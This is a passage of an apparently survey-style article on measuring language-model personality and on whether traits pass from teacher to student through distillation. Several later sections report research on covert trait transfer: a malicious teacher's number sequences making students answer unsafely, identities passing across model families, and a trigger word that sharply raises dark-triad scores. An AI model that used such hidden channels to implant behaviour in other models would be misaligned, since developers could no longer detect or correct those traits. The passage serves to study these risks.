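Self-descriptions and people's ratings correlated at only .09 on average. Verbosity was a partial exception at .40, but GPT-5.4 Nano influences this result too, because people also rated it the least verbose of the 25 models. The verbosity correlation ranged from .20 to .47 depending on which developer Contreras left out. Models' self-described verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words they wrote (*r* = .12).

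Llama 4 Maverick shows how large the mismatch can be. Its self-reported guardedness, which Contreras calculated by averaging its answers to statements such as "I would rather refuse a harmless request than accidentally fulfill a harmful one", was 0.3 standard deviations below the average model's. People rated its actual responses on the statement "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked", and this score was 1.9 standard deviations above average, second only to Amazon's Nova 2 Pro. The standard error of the human score is about 0.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

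Maverick does not necessarily describe itself wrongly. Someone may feel that an answer "held back" because it is bland rather than because the model was cautious. In the per-model scores that Contreras provides, people's ratings of guardedness and responsiveness correlate at about −.75 across the 25 models, while the self-reported scores for these two traits are nearly unrelated. The raters may have based both ratings partly on one general impression of how helpful an answer was.

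The choice of messages matters too. Only four of the 20 were meant to bring out guardedness, such as a request for a thriller scene about obtaining a fake driver's licence. On those four, self-description and people's ratings of guardedness correlated at +.35, compared with −.14 on all 20. But the +.35 is based on only six to nine ratings per model, and the correlation for responsiveness fell from +.18 on all 20 messages to −.42 on the four meant to bring out that trait. Contreras treats both results as ideas for further research.

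Whole profiles are the important comparison for claims about descent. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 come from three different developers, yet their self-reported profiles correlate at .87 to .93 after centring. Their profiles from people's ratings correlate at .08, .36 and −.84 for the same three pairs. The rating-based correlations are very rough, because the human scores for these models have standard errors of up to 1.3 and there are only five traits to compare. Still, someone who had only the questionnaire results would think these models were unusually closely related, and people's ratings show no evidence of that.

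### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges could rate far more answers than people can, which would reduce random error but not bias. In Contreras's data, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with an answer's word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The judges came close to measuring only length, whereas people presumably also considered whether the extra words were useful. A student that has learned to match its teacher's answer length would therefore look like its teacher to an LLM judge, even if people noticed other differences.

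Another problem is that the judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated with models' self-descriptions much more strongly than people's ratings did (.53 against .18). People's ratings were less reliable, but this explains little of the gap, since correcting for it raises the .18 only to .26. The length, formatting and enthusiasm of the answers don't explain the gap either, because controlling for them raised the correlation with the judges to .67. Contreras suggests that the judges and the models they rate may have learned the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds.

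The three correlations can be used to check whether the judges share something with the self-descriptions that people's ratings lack. If a single underlying quality accounted for all three measures, the correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed value is .18, although with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between .53 and .18 is statistically significant (*p* = .04), but Contreras notes that it wouldn't remain so after correction for testing all five factors.

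Using several judges helps only with the errors they don't share. Contreras used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did not let any of them rate models from its own developer, because LLM judges tend to favour their own output. A study of distillation needs a stricter rule that also keeps the teacher and its close relatives from rating the student, because they could give higher ratings to a student that had merely picked up the teacher's phrasing.

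### Self-reports and behavioural tasks

Another approach is to give models tasks that psychologists use to measure behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, followed by four kinds of task:

- a game in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, which measures risk-taking
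- a word-association test for social bias
- factual questions on which the model rates its confidence and later reconsiders it, which measure honesty
- moral dilemmas that the model answers once alone and once after a user has disagreed, which measure sycophancy.

Han and colleagues measured each model's traits and its behaviour on every task 27 times, varying the system prompt, temperature and random seed. They then tested whether the trait scores predicted the behaviour. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of those significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The exception was Qwen3-235B, for which 82% of all links ran in the expected direction.

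Instructing a model to play an agreeable character clearly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy. On five of six traits, questionnaire scores varied less between runs in instruction-tuned models than in their base models. So instruction tuning makes self-reports steadier but doesn't appear to make them predict behaviour.

Two features of the design weaken this result. Han and colleagues took the expected directions from research on people, but a trait might be linked to behaviour differently in a language model. They also looked for links across repeated runs of the same model, where trait scores vary too little to predict much.

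Much the same group followed this up with a test that gave self-reports a better chance of matching behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than .20. They therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour in the coming task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The questionnaire also presented a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The models did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one.

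| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The first two columns give average correlations within each model, using one scale of the questionnaire for each task. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled all the scales they analysed for the first three tasks, the same-conversation correlation was .40, about as high as in studies of people. Under the same conditions, the correlation for Big Five scores was at most .07. On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

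The last column shows how similarly the models behaved with and without the questionnaire in view. For sycophancy there was no similarity, so the questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. When the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still behaved in line with their self-reports overall. Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

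This matters for behavioural measures as well as questionnaires. Sycophancy in this task depended so much on the preceding text that it hardly counts as a trait, and a teacher and student could differ on it because of a detail in the prompt. Researchers should check that a behaviour recurs across conversations before comparing models on it.

These studies mostly test whether one model's answers and actions vary together. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* compares 25 models with each other. It turns items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas in which a user wants advice, such as whether to book a trip before a sale ends in five minutes. The models answered in their own words, and an LLM judge recorded which of two actions they recommended. On dilemmas that divided people, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time, though all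 had rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. A model's rank on a self-reported trait often did not predict its rank in behaviour.

The same experiment shows that similar behaviour isn't evidence of descent either. The researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families. On average, at least 83% of the ten recommended the same action, even on dilemmas that split people evenly. Two of these models picked at random would therefore agree about 70% of the time or more, so a student's agreement with its teacher on 75% of such dilemmas is almost no evidence of descent. Centring works here as it does for questionnaire scores, so the informative dilemmas are those on which the teacher's recommendation differs from that of most other models.

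### Trait directions in a model's activations

Measuring a model's internal activity could avoid relying on its self-descriptions or the wording of particular answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common technique, the persona vector. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, average its activations in each condition, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activation space. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it.

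Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned this technique into a personality test. They also record the average activation under a neutral prompt and calculate how far along the direction it lies. If *h*₊, *h*₋ and *h*₀ are the average activations when the prompt promotes the trait, discourages it or is neutral, then

*v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋

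*c* = (*h*₀ − *h*₋)·*v* / (*v*·*v*).

The position *c* is 0 if the neutral activation is level with the trait-avoiding one and 1 if it is level with the trait-promoting one. Ma and colleagues convert it to a score using an LLM judge, which rates the model's answers in the two extreme conditions from 0 to 100. If these ratings average *s*₋ and *s*₊, the trait score is

*s*₋ + *c*(*s*₊ − *s*₋).

For example, with extremes of 20 and 90 and a position of 0.4, a model scores 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48.

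Ma and colleagues applied this method and three others to three small open models, each with ten variants of the prompts. For Qwen-2.5-7B's extraversion, the standard deviation across variants was 2.5 points with the activation method, 10.5 and 12.8 with two questionnaires, and 15.3 when a judge rated the model's ordinary answers. For agreeableness, the activation method was only slightly more stable than the judge (0.68 against 0.69).

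The gain in stability doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a method that always returned 50 would be perfectly stable. The methods also disagree about which model has more of a trait. According to the judge's ratings of ordinary answers, Qwen-2.5-7B is more extraverted than Llama-3-8B (59 against 39), whereas the activation method puts Llama ahead (51 against 43). Ma and colleagues did not compare the scores with people's ratings, so it is unclear which ranking is right.

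#### Why two families don't share a scale

Comparing the extraversion direction in a teacher with the one in a student from another family would be meaningless. If someone reorders the activations in a network and reorders its weights to match, the network will write exactly the same text, but the numbers in its extraversion direction will be in a different order. A direction of (1, 0) could become (0, 1), and the similarity between the two would be zero although the models behave identically. Separately trained networks have no common order, and their lists of activations may differ in length.

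The position *c* avoids this problem because reordering doesn't change it, but it measures each model against its own extremes. Suppose prompts can move model A from 10 to 90 on the judge's scale, and model B only from 40 to 70. A position of 0.5 then corresponds to a score of 50 for A and 55 for B. Only the judge's ratings put the two models on a common scale, so comparisons between them are again subject to the judge's biases. The conversion also assumes that expressed extraversion rises linearly between the two extremes, which may not hold equally well for both models.

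Researchers could instead compare the angles between trait directions within each model, since reordering leaves these unchanged too. This would show, for example, whether extraversion and openness have similar directions in both models. However, the angles don't measure how much of each trait a model has. Unrelated models may also arrange the traits similarly because they learned the same word meanings.

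Activations are more promising for measuring how distillation changes a single student. Training adjusts the student's weights but doesn't replace the network, so its coordinates largely keep their meaning. A researcher could find the trait's direction in the original student and measure how far the default activation moves along it after training. Training might also change how the network represents the trait, so it would be wise to find the direction again afterwards and check that it is nearly the same. This method doesn't require the teacher's activations, so it can be used when the teacher is a closed model.

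### Choosing a measure of inherited character

A claim that a student has inherited its teacher's character should rest on how both models behave in ordinary conversations, as rated by people who don't know which model wrote each response. Matching questionnaire answers support only the narrower claim that the student has learned to describe itself as its teacher does. A shift in the student's activations could strengthen the case for inherited character, but only if the student's behaviour changes in the same direction.

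Behavioural tasks suffer from response bias as well. Meyer and colleagues found it in choices between gambles, and in the card game a model biased towards large numbers will look like a risk-taker. Free-form answers avoid numbered options, though a model may still tend to recommend whichever action the user mentions first. Researchers can measure this bias by reversing the order of the actions in half of the conversations and checking whether the recommendation changes. For a trait such as risk-taking, this is easier than writing two questionnaire items with exactly opposite meanings.

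Cost is a harder problem. Contreras's human ratings had reliabilities between .31 and .62 with a median of 37 ratings per model. If *R* is the current reliability, collecting *k* times as many ratings should raise it to

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

Measuring guardedness with a reliability of .80 would take about 90 ratings per model, and verbosity and deference would take about 330 each. Those ratings would have to come from new raters and cover new messages, because 20 messages are a small sample of what users ask.

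## Versions and siblings within one family

If lineage determined a model's character, versions of the same model should have similar trait profiles. Comparing these versions helps us judge how much weight to give similarities or differences between models from different families.

### Forty traits in three families

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compares models by their answers to ordinary prompts instead of by questionnaire. Its November 2026 revision covers ten versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each model answered 500 English-language prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. An LLM judge then compared each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt and decided which showed more of each of 40 traits, such as politeness, humour or use of bold text. The judge could also mark a trait as irrelevant to the pair.

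The score for a trait, called its strength, is the share of pairs in which the trait is relevant multiplied by Cohen's kappa, which here measures how consistently the judge picks one model's answers over the other's. If each model's answer comes first equally often, this works out as

strength = share of pairs in which the model shows the trait more − share in which GPT-4o does.

For example, a model that is more polite than GPT-4o in 45% of pairs and less polite in 15% has a strength of +0.30 for politeness. The score reflects how often the two differ but not by how much, so a model that always used slightly more bold text than GPT-4o would get the maximum of 1.

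Findeis and colleagues measure change within a family by taking the difference between the highest and lowest strength among its versions on each trait, then averaging these differences over all 40 traits. On bold and italic text, for instance, GPT-5-Chat scored 0.69, GPT-5.1-Chat −0.50 and GPT-5.3-Chat −0.43, so the difference is 1.19. The last column of the table gives the average without four traits that concern length and layout: bold and italics, structured formatting, verbosity and conciseness.

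| Family | Versions | Trait that changed most | Average largest difference | Without length and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat, GPT-5.3-Chat | Bold and italics (1.19) | 0.26 | about 0.17 |
| Claude | 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Bold and italics (0.76) | 0.13 | about 0.10 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | Politeness (0.65) | 0.13 | about 0.12 |

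ChatGPT changed most, even though its versions came out closer together than those of the other families. But much of the gap comes from shorter, plainer answers, and this change counts several times in the average because verbosity and conciseness are near opposites. The measure also tends to rise with the number of versions. Three draws from a normal distribution typically span about 1.7 standard deviations, and four span about 2.1. Claude had four versions and still matched Gemini, so it was probably slightly more stable.

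Findeis and colleagues left GPT-4o out of the ChatGPT average because it is older than all the other models. Including it would hardly have changed the result, since its scores are zero by definition and zero mostly lies between the other versions' scores. A more important limitation is that they tested only default personalities, which users of some services can change in the settings. Three of the Claude versions are Sonnet models and the fourth is an Opus model, so some of the change in that family may reflect the type of model rather than its generation.

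The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated all the traits of a pair at once, so a general impression of an answer could have affected many of its ratings. To check the method, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs on ten traits themselves and found strong agreement with LLM judges. They also found that using a Gemini judge on Gemini models had some effect, but not enough to change the main results. Similarly, judges in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. But training a judge to have a different character shifted its scores on identical stories, so the choice of judge can matter even within a family. When Findeis and colleagues used a different judge on 333 pairs per model, GPT-5.3-Chat's verbosity was −0.26 instead of −0.58. It was still the least verbose of the three models they compared, but the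 shift was larger than the average change within any of the families.

### Siblings and competitors

Unlike the average largest difference, the published scores can show whether a model is closer to its siblings than to its competitors. They include 28 traits for all ten models, and the table gives the average absolute difference between two models' scores on those traits.

| Pair of models | Average difference |
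|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-Chat and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.12 |

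Neighbouring versions of Claude and Gemini can be very alike. A difference of 0.06 is close to the lowest one could expect, since sampling error alone would produce about 0.02 between identical models. But GPT-5-Chat is closer to Claude Opus 4.7 than to either of its own successors, and Opus 4.7 is closer to GPT-5-Chat than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four length and layout traits don't fully explain the first result. Without them, GPT-5-Chat still differs less from Opus 4.7 (about 0.10) than from GPT-5.3-Chat (about 0.15) or GPT-5.1-Chat (about 0.23).

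These comparisons are indirect because the judge never compared GPT-5-Chat's answers directly with Claude's. Two models could be more polite than GPT-4o equally often, but on different prompts or to different degrees. Score differences are still more reliable here than profile correlations, because every score is relative to GPT-4o, and anything unusual about GPT-4o would make all the newer models' profiles correlate.

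Families can also become more alike over time without one descending from another. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users on their questions far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), and GPT-5-Chat somewhat more (0.20). The latest version of each family in the study scores between −0.01 and 0.03. Developers may have responded to the same complaints about flattery.

Models with nearly the same name and release date can have different profiles. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, while an experimental version was running on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues couldn't access the experimental model, so they gave the public model the same prompts and compared its answers with the experimental model's, which the Arena team had published. The experimental version's strength was 0.97 for verbosity, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for complimenting the user and 0.87 for expressing emotion.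 These scores are all close to the maximum, which means the two models differed in manner on nearly every prompt. It isn't possible to tell from the answers alone whether different training or different instructions caused this. Plisiecki and colleagues also found large gaps between models from the same provider on the component that dominates their questionnaire scores.

Versions of a family may also differ in how easily their scores change. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to models playing assigned characters, then repeated it either with nothing in between or after the character had gone through a life event. Without an event, the scores of two Qwen models changed by similar amounts, averaging 0.025 and 0.027. After an event, Qwen2.5-14B's scores changed by 0.205 and Qwen3.5-9B's by 0.126. The models differ in both size and generation, so this comparison can't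 separate the effects of the two factors.

### One model trained further on different texts

Released versions differ in so many ways that comparing their profiles can't show what caused a change. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of one base model, Llama-3-8B, on different kinds of text, producing eleven variants trained on about 68.6 million tokens each. The "Legal Analyst" was trained on US court documents, for example, and the "Technical Communicator" on programming forums and code. The researchers then gave each variant the 1,000-item Machine Personality Inventory, a multiple-choice Big Five questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

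| Trait | Original model | Lowest variant | Highest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (Legal Analyst) | 3.27 (Health Advisor) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (Cultural Scholar) | 3.46 (Health Advisor) |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two variants) | 3.16 (two variants) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (Legal Analyst) | 3.14 (Scientific Mathematician) |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (Literary Classicist) | 3.15 (Health Advisor) |

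Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure to a field of text gives a model a stable personality, but the scores support this only weakly. Each variant's answers to the items on one scale have a standard deviation of about 1.3. If eleven models answered roughly 200 items per trait at random with this spread, their average scores would typically span about 0.29 points. The actual ranges for extraversion and agreeableness are 0.25 and 0.28, so chance could explain them. The ranges for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism are wider, at 0.50, 0.53 and 0.40, so the variants probably do differ in some way.

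The differences between variants may not reflect personality, though. The variants had no training as assistants, and questionnaires work poorly on base models. All the scores are near the midpoint of 3, so even a modest response bias could matter. If 30% of the items are reverse-keyed, a bias of 0.5 towards agreeing adds 0.2 points to a score, which is large compared with most of the differences between variants. Training on legal or medical text could easily change which answer option a model prefers.

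The Health Advisor's results seem to reflect such a bias. It has the highest score of the eleven variants on openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, and ties for the highest on extraversion. People who score high on conscientiousness tend to score low on neuroticism, but a model that leans towards agreeing would score high on both if most of the items were forward-keyed. Separate averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would show whether the model has this bias.

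Wang and colleagues also use features of the training text to explain particular scores. They attribute the Scientific Mathematician's agreeableness to the frequent "we" in mathematical writing, which they say presents reasoning as a cooperative activity. But this variant scored 0.07 points above the original model, which is less than the standard error of a single score (about 0.09). The training texts also differ in many respects, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

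All eleven variants scored below the original model on extraversion, by 0.17 to 0.42 points, whether they were trained on novels, court documents or code. This shared drop is hard to attribute to the content of the texts. It resembles the drift that Hunter and colleagues observed, in which fine-tuning changed a model's scores whichever trait it targeted. Siblings can therefore differ from their parent in the same way simply because they went through the same kind of training.

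Wang and colleagues trained only one variant on each set of texts. A second run on the same court documents might have given a different profile, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between variants comes from the texts.

### Sixty runs from the same starting point

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 separate copies of the chat model Qwen3.5-2B, each on rewards it chose itself. The training used 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, including questions about AI risk, its welfare and moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, then gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. In half of the runs, when the model was asked for a reward, it was also told that it was in training and could use this chance to shape itself. In the other half, it was simply asked for a grade.

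The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. An answer with reward *r* has an advantage of

(*r* − mean reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Giving every answer a 9 therefore teaches the model nothing. If it happens to give emotional answers a 9 and plain ones a 7, it will write more emotional answers, and may then come to rate them differently too. This feedback could turn small random differences between runs into large ones.

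All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, and one became a Party loyalist. Others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as complete and deserving full marks. What a model calls itself is also poor evidence of its descent. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but after training, some of its descendants claimed to be other models, including Llama-3, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

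Zhong describes the experiment as mostly a toy project and did not test how most of the design choices affected the outcome. The original model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering, whereas many of the trained models claimed feelings or consciousness. However, many of the trained models also tend to answer "yes" to any question, which would lead them to make all of these claims, so Zhong also shows the results without the models that say yes excessively. This is the same problem as response bias in a questionnaire, and the training appears to have caused it here.

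The trained models were largely consistent in their answers to different questions, which suggests that many of them had settled into a character instead of answering at random. But Zhong did not measure standard traits, so profile correlations between the runs can't be calculated. The model is also very small, and developers don't normally let a model set its own rewards without criteria. Ordinary training, with the same external reward in every run, should produce less variation. Still, the experiment shows that models with identical weights and identical prompts can end up with very different characters.

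### When the starting model still matters

When a fixed reward leaves the character open, the starting model can strongly influence which characters appear and how much they vary between runs. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, reinforcement learning discouraged Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying who they should be instead. Most of the Mistral runs produced the same character, a Catholic American woman. The Llama runs varied more, but most produced rural, working-class Americans.

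The prompt can also change a model's measured traits, as it did for the agent systems built on GPT-4o-mini. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model that had learned an invented word during training. Without the word in its system prompt, the model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy on the TRAIT test. With the word, all three scores rose nearly to the top of the scale, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, and extraversion and neuroticism rose. A researcher who didn't know the word would find only the first profile. If one copy of the model had the word in its prompt and another didn't, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the two were unrelated.

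Siblings' profiles can differ widely, and a student that doesn't resemble its teacher may still descend from it. To show that a teacher changed its student, researchers also have to account for variation between training runs. If repeated runs with the same teacher give trait scores with a standard deviation of *s*, the scores of two students with different teachers must differ by about 2.8*s* for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With five students per teacher, the two averages need to differ by only about 1.2*s*, provided that *s* is known.

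## Students of teachers that were given a trait on purpose

To test whether a trait passes from teacher to student, researchers can give the teacher a trait that neither model had before. The teacher then writes training data that do not mention the trait, and the researchers train a student on the data and measure the trait in it. They train another copy of the student in the same way on data from a control teacher, the same teacher model without the trait.

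The control matters because distillation can change a student's score whatever the teacher's character. The finished student's score has three parts:

final score = original score + effect of distillation itself + effect of the trait.

The control teacher's student has the first two parts but not the last. Subtracting its score therefore leaves the effect of the trait, plus random variation between training runs.

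### Numbers that carry a preference

The best-known experiments of this kind use data that seem to have no content. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described how a student can pick up its teacher's trait from such data, and called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In one experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls. The teacher then continued short lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any answer that contained anything else. They fine-tuned an unmodified copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these answers and asked it for its favourite animal. The copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before training. Numbers from a control teacher without the prompt had no such effect.

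The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models. For example, training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not give it the teacher's preferences. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a code for "owl" that any model could learn. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but these two models reportedly started from the same weights.

### Why the starting weights matter

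Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights, which helps explain this pattern. Suppose a small training step gives the teacher the trait by adding δ to its weights. The teacher's output for any given input then changes by about *J*δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the weights.

The student still has the original weights, and it learns to imitate the teacher's output for that input. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

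η*J*ᵀ*J*δ.

The dot product of this change with the teacher's change shows whether the two point in similar directions:

δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η|*J*δ|².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's step followed the gradient to reduce some loss, such as one that is low when the model names owls. A small enough step by the student will then also reduce that loss or, to a first approximation, leave it unchanged. The argument doesn't depend on what the input is about, so the input can be a list of numbers.

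The argument fails when the student starts from different weights. The student's derivatives then differ from the teacher's, and a weight in one network has no counterpart in the other, so the dot product could have either sign. Transfer between unlike models is still possible, but it is no longer guaranteed.

Even when the teacher and student start from identical weights, the theorem covers only one small training step, and it guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. It also does not strictly apply to the owl experiment, where a prompt changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. Tang and Yen cite later research that describes subliminal learning as the distillation of a steering vector. On this account, the prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, and training changes the student's weights so that they produce the same shift.

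The push seems to affect much of the network. In one experiment from *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student learned to match only a random subset of the dimensions of the teacher's internal state. With 500 or more dimensions, the student's bias was close to the teacher's. The bias shrank gradually with fewer dimensions and largely disappeared only with one.

Whether the student picks up the trait also depends on how researchers train it. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added component. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that subliminal learning is typically absent when training can change all the weights, and that LoRA or an explicit penalty on large changes can make it strong. This is surprising because one would expect such restrictions to limit unintended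 changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that a general push towards owls may be simpler than many separate adjustments to number sequences.

However, transfer does not always require LoRA. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its bias by adding a vector to its activations instead of prompting it. The bias then passed to the student much more reliably, with or without LoRA. When an experiment finds no transfer, the result may therefore be due more to the training method than to the two models.

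### When a preference for tigers becomes a preference for lions

A student can also pick up a trait that resembles the teacher's but isn't the same. To study this, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for one of 16 animals and trained students on different amounts of their number sequences. They calculated an adjusted score for every animal:

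adjusted score = score of the trait teacher's student − score of the control teacher's student.

They also calculated a margin, which is the adjusted score of the teacher's animal minus the highest adjusted score of any other animal. A positive margin means the teacher's animal gained more than any other animal.

The margin was positive for only 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. For 16 plants, the number rose from 2 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000. With small datasets, students often preferred a related or more popular choice instead. They could end up preferring lions when the teacher preferred big cats, whales when it preferred dolphins, and owls when it preferred ravens or eagles.

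One likely reason is that models name some animals more often than others even without the trait. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, the probability of naming the lion rose by .37, to .89, so it must have been about .52 without the trait. For the bear, the probability without the trait was only .06.

Suppose a control student names the tiger 6% of the time and the lion 52%. Training on a few number sequences from a teacher that prefers tigers might do little more than make a student favour big cats in general, tripling the relative weight of both answers. The lion then rises to 72% and the tiger to 8%. The lion's adjusted score is +20 points and the tiger's is +2, so the tiger's margin is −18. If more data then raise the tiger's weight to 100 times its original value while the lion's stays at three times, the tiger gets 75% and the lion 20%, and the tiger's margin becomes strongly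 positive.

Strengthening the original push would not be enough in this example, because it favours both animals equally. Dong and colleagues found something similar when they multiplied the weight changes of students trained on small amounts of data about plant preferences. In several cases, no multiple made the teacher's preferred plant overtake its rival. Additional data therefore changed the direction of the student's update as well as its size.

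Repeating the same data did not have this effect. In one test, every student saw 60,000 examples in total, and the teacher's trait became clearer as the number of different examples grew. This suggests that each number sequence is a very noisy signal of the trait, and that averaging over many of them gradually separates tigers from lions.

These results complicate any attempt to trace a student to its teacher. Someone trying to tell whether a student's teacher preferred tigers or lions could choose the wrong one if the student was trained on little data. A developer who tests a small pilot dataset also can't assume that the full dataset will have the same effect.

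The same method can transfer more than preferences. Dong and colleagues used a system prompt to make a teacher malicious, then trained students on its number sequences. Five people judged the students' answers to 300 prompts. By majority vote, they rated 38.0% of the answers unsafe after training on 40,000 examples, compared with 3.3% for the control student. The students' judgment on open questions had evidently gotten worse, but they were about as likely as before to begin their responses to harmful requests with a refusal.

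### Teachers and students from different families

Dong and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach students from other model families. Even number sequences from the unmodified Qwen model shifted the students' choices of animals and plants considerably. Without a control teacher, the researchers could have mistaken these shifts for transfer of the trait. The adjusted scores for several traits still rose with the amount of data, but the effects were weaker and less stable than when the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

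Another trait, the model's identity, passed between families much more clearly. The researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, and trained a Gemma student on its data after removing all the names. Each of the five identities eventually became the student's top choice. This took 20,000 examples for Qwen, 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for Claude and GPT.

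The failures that Cloud and colleagues reported seem to conflict with this, but they may partly reflect a shortage of data. Their owl experiment used only 10,000 examples, and Dong and colleagues needed at least twice as many here. It's still unclear why identity passes between families more easily than a favourite animal, or what in the data carries it.

As in Zhong's experiment, a model's name for itself is poor evidence of which model it learned from. A Gemma model that calls itself GPT may have learned from a Qwen model that was told to be GPT.

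### Correct answers from harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers

Tang and Yen had their teachers answer ordinary science and reasoning questions, because developers don't usually distill models on lists of numbers. They made the teachers with a form of adversarial training based on 22 short scenarios, such as a planned change with a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B learned to continue this scenario by delaying the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to continue it by treating 2% as low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers pushed each model's activations towards the opposite continuation, so it had to learn to resist the push.

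The students' datasets included only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so they all contained the same questions and no wrong final answers. A test called ManagerBench then measured how the students made business decisions. In one scenario, an AI system that manages deliveries can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of such scenarios in which each model avoided the harmful option.

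| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.0 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The two modified teachers differ by 31.4 points. Their students differ by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite, so these students acquired most of the difference, even though Granite comes from another developer. Ministral acquired about half of it.

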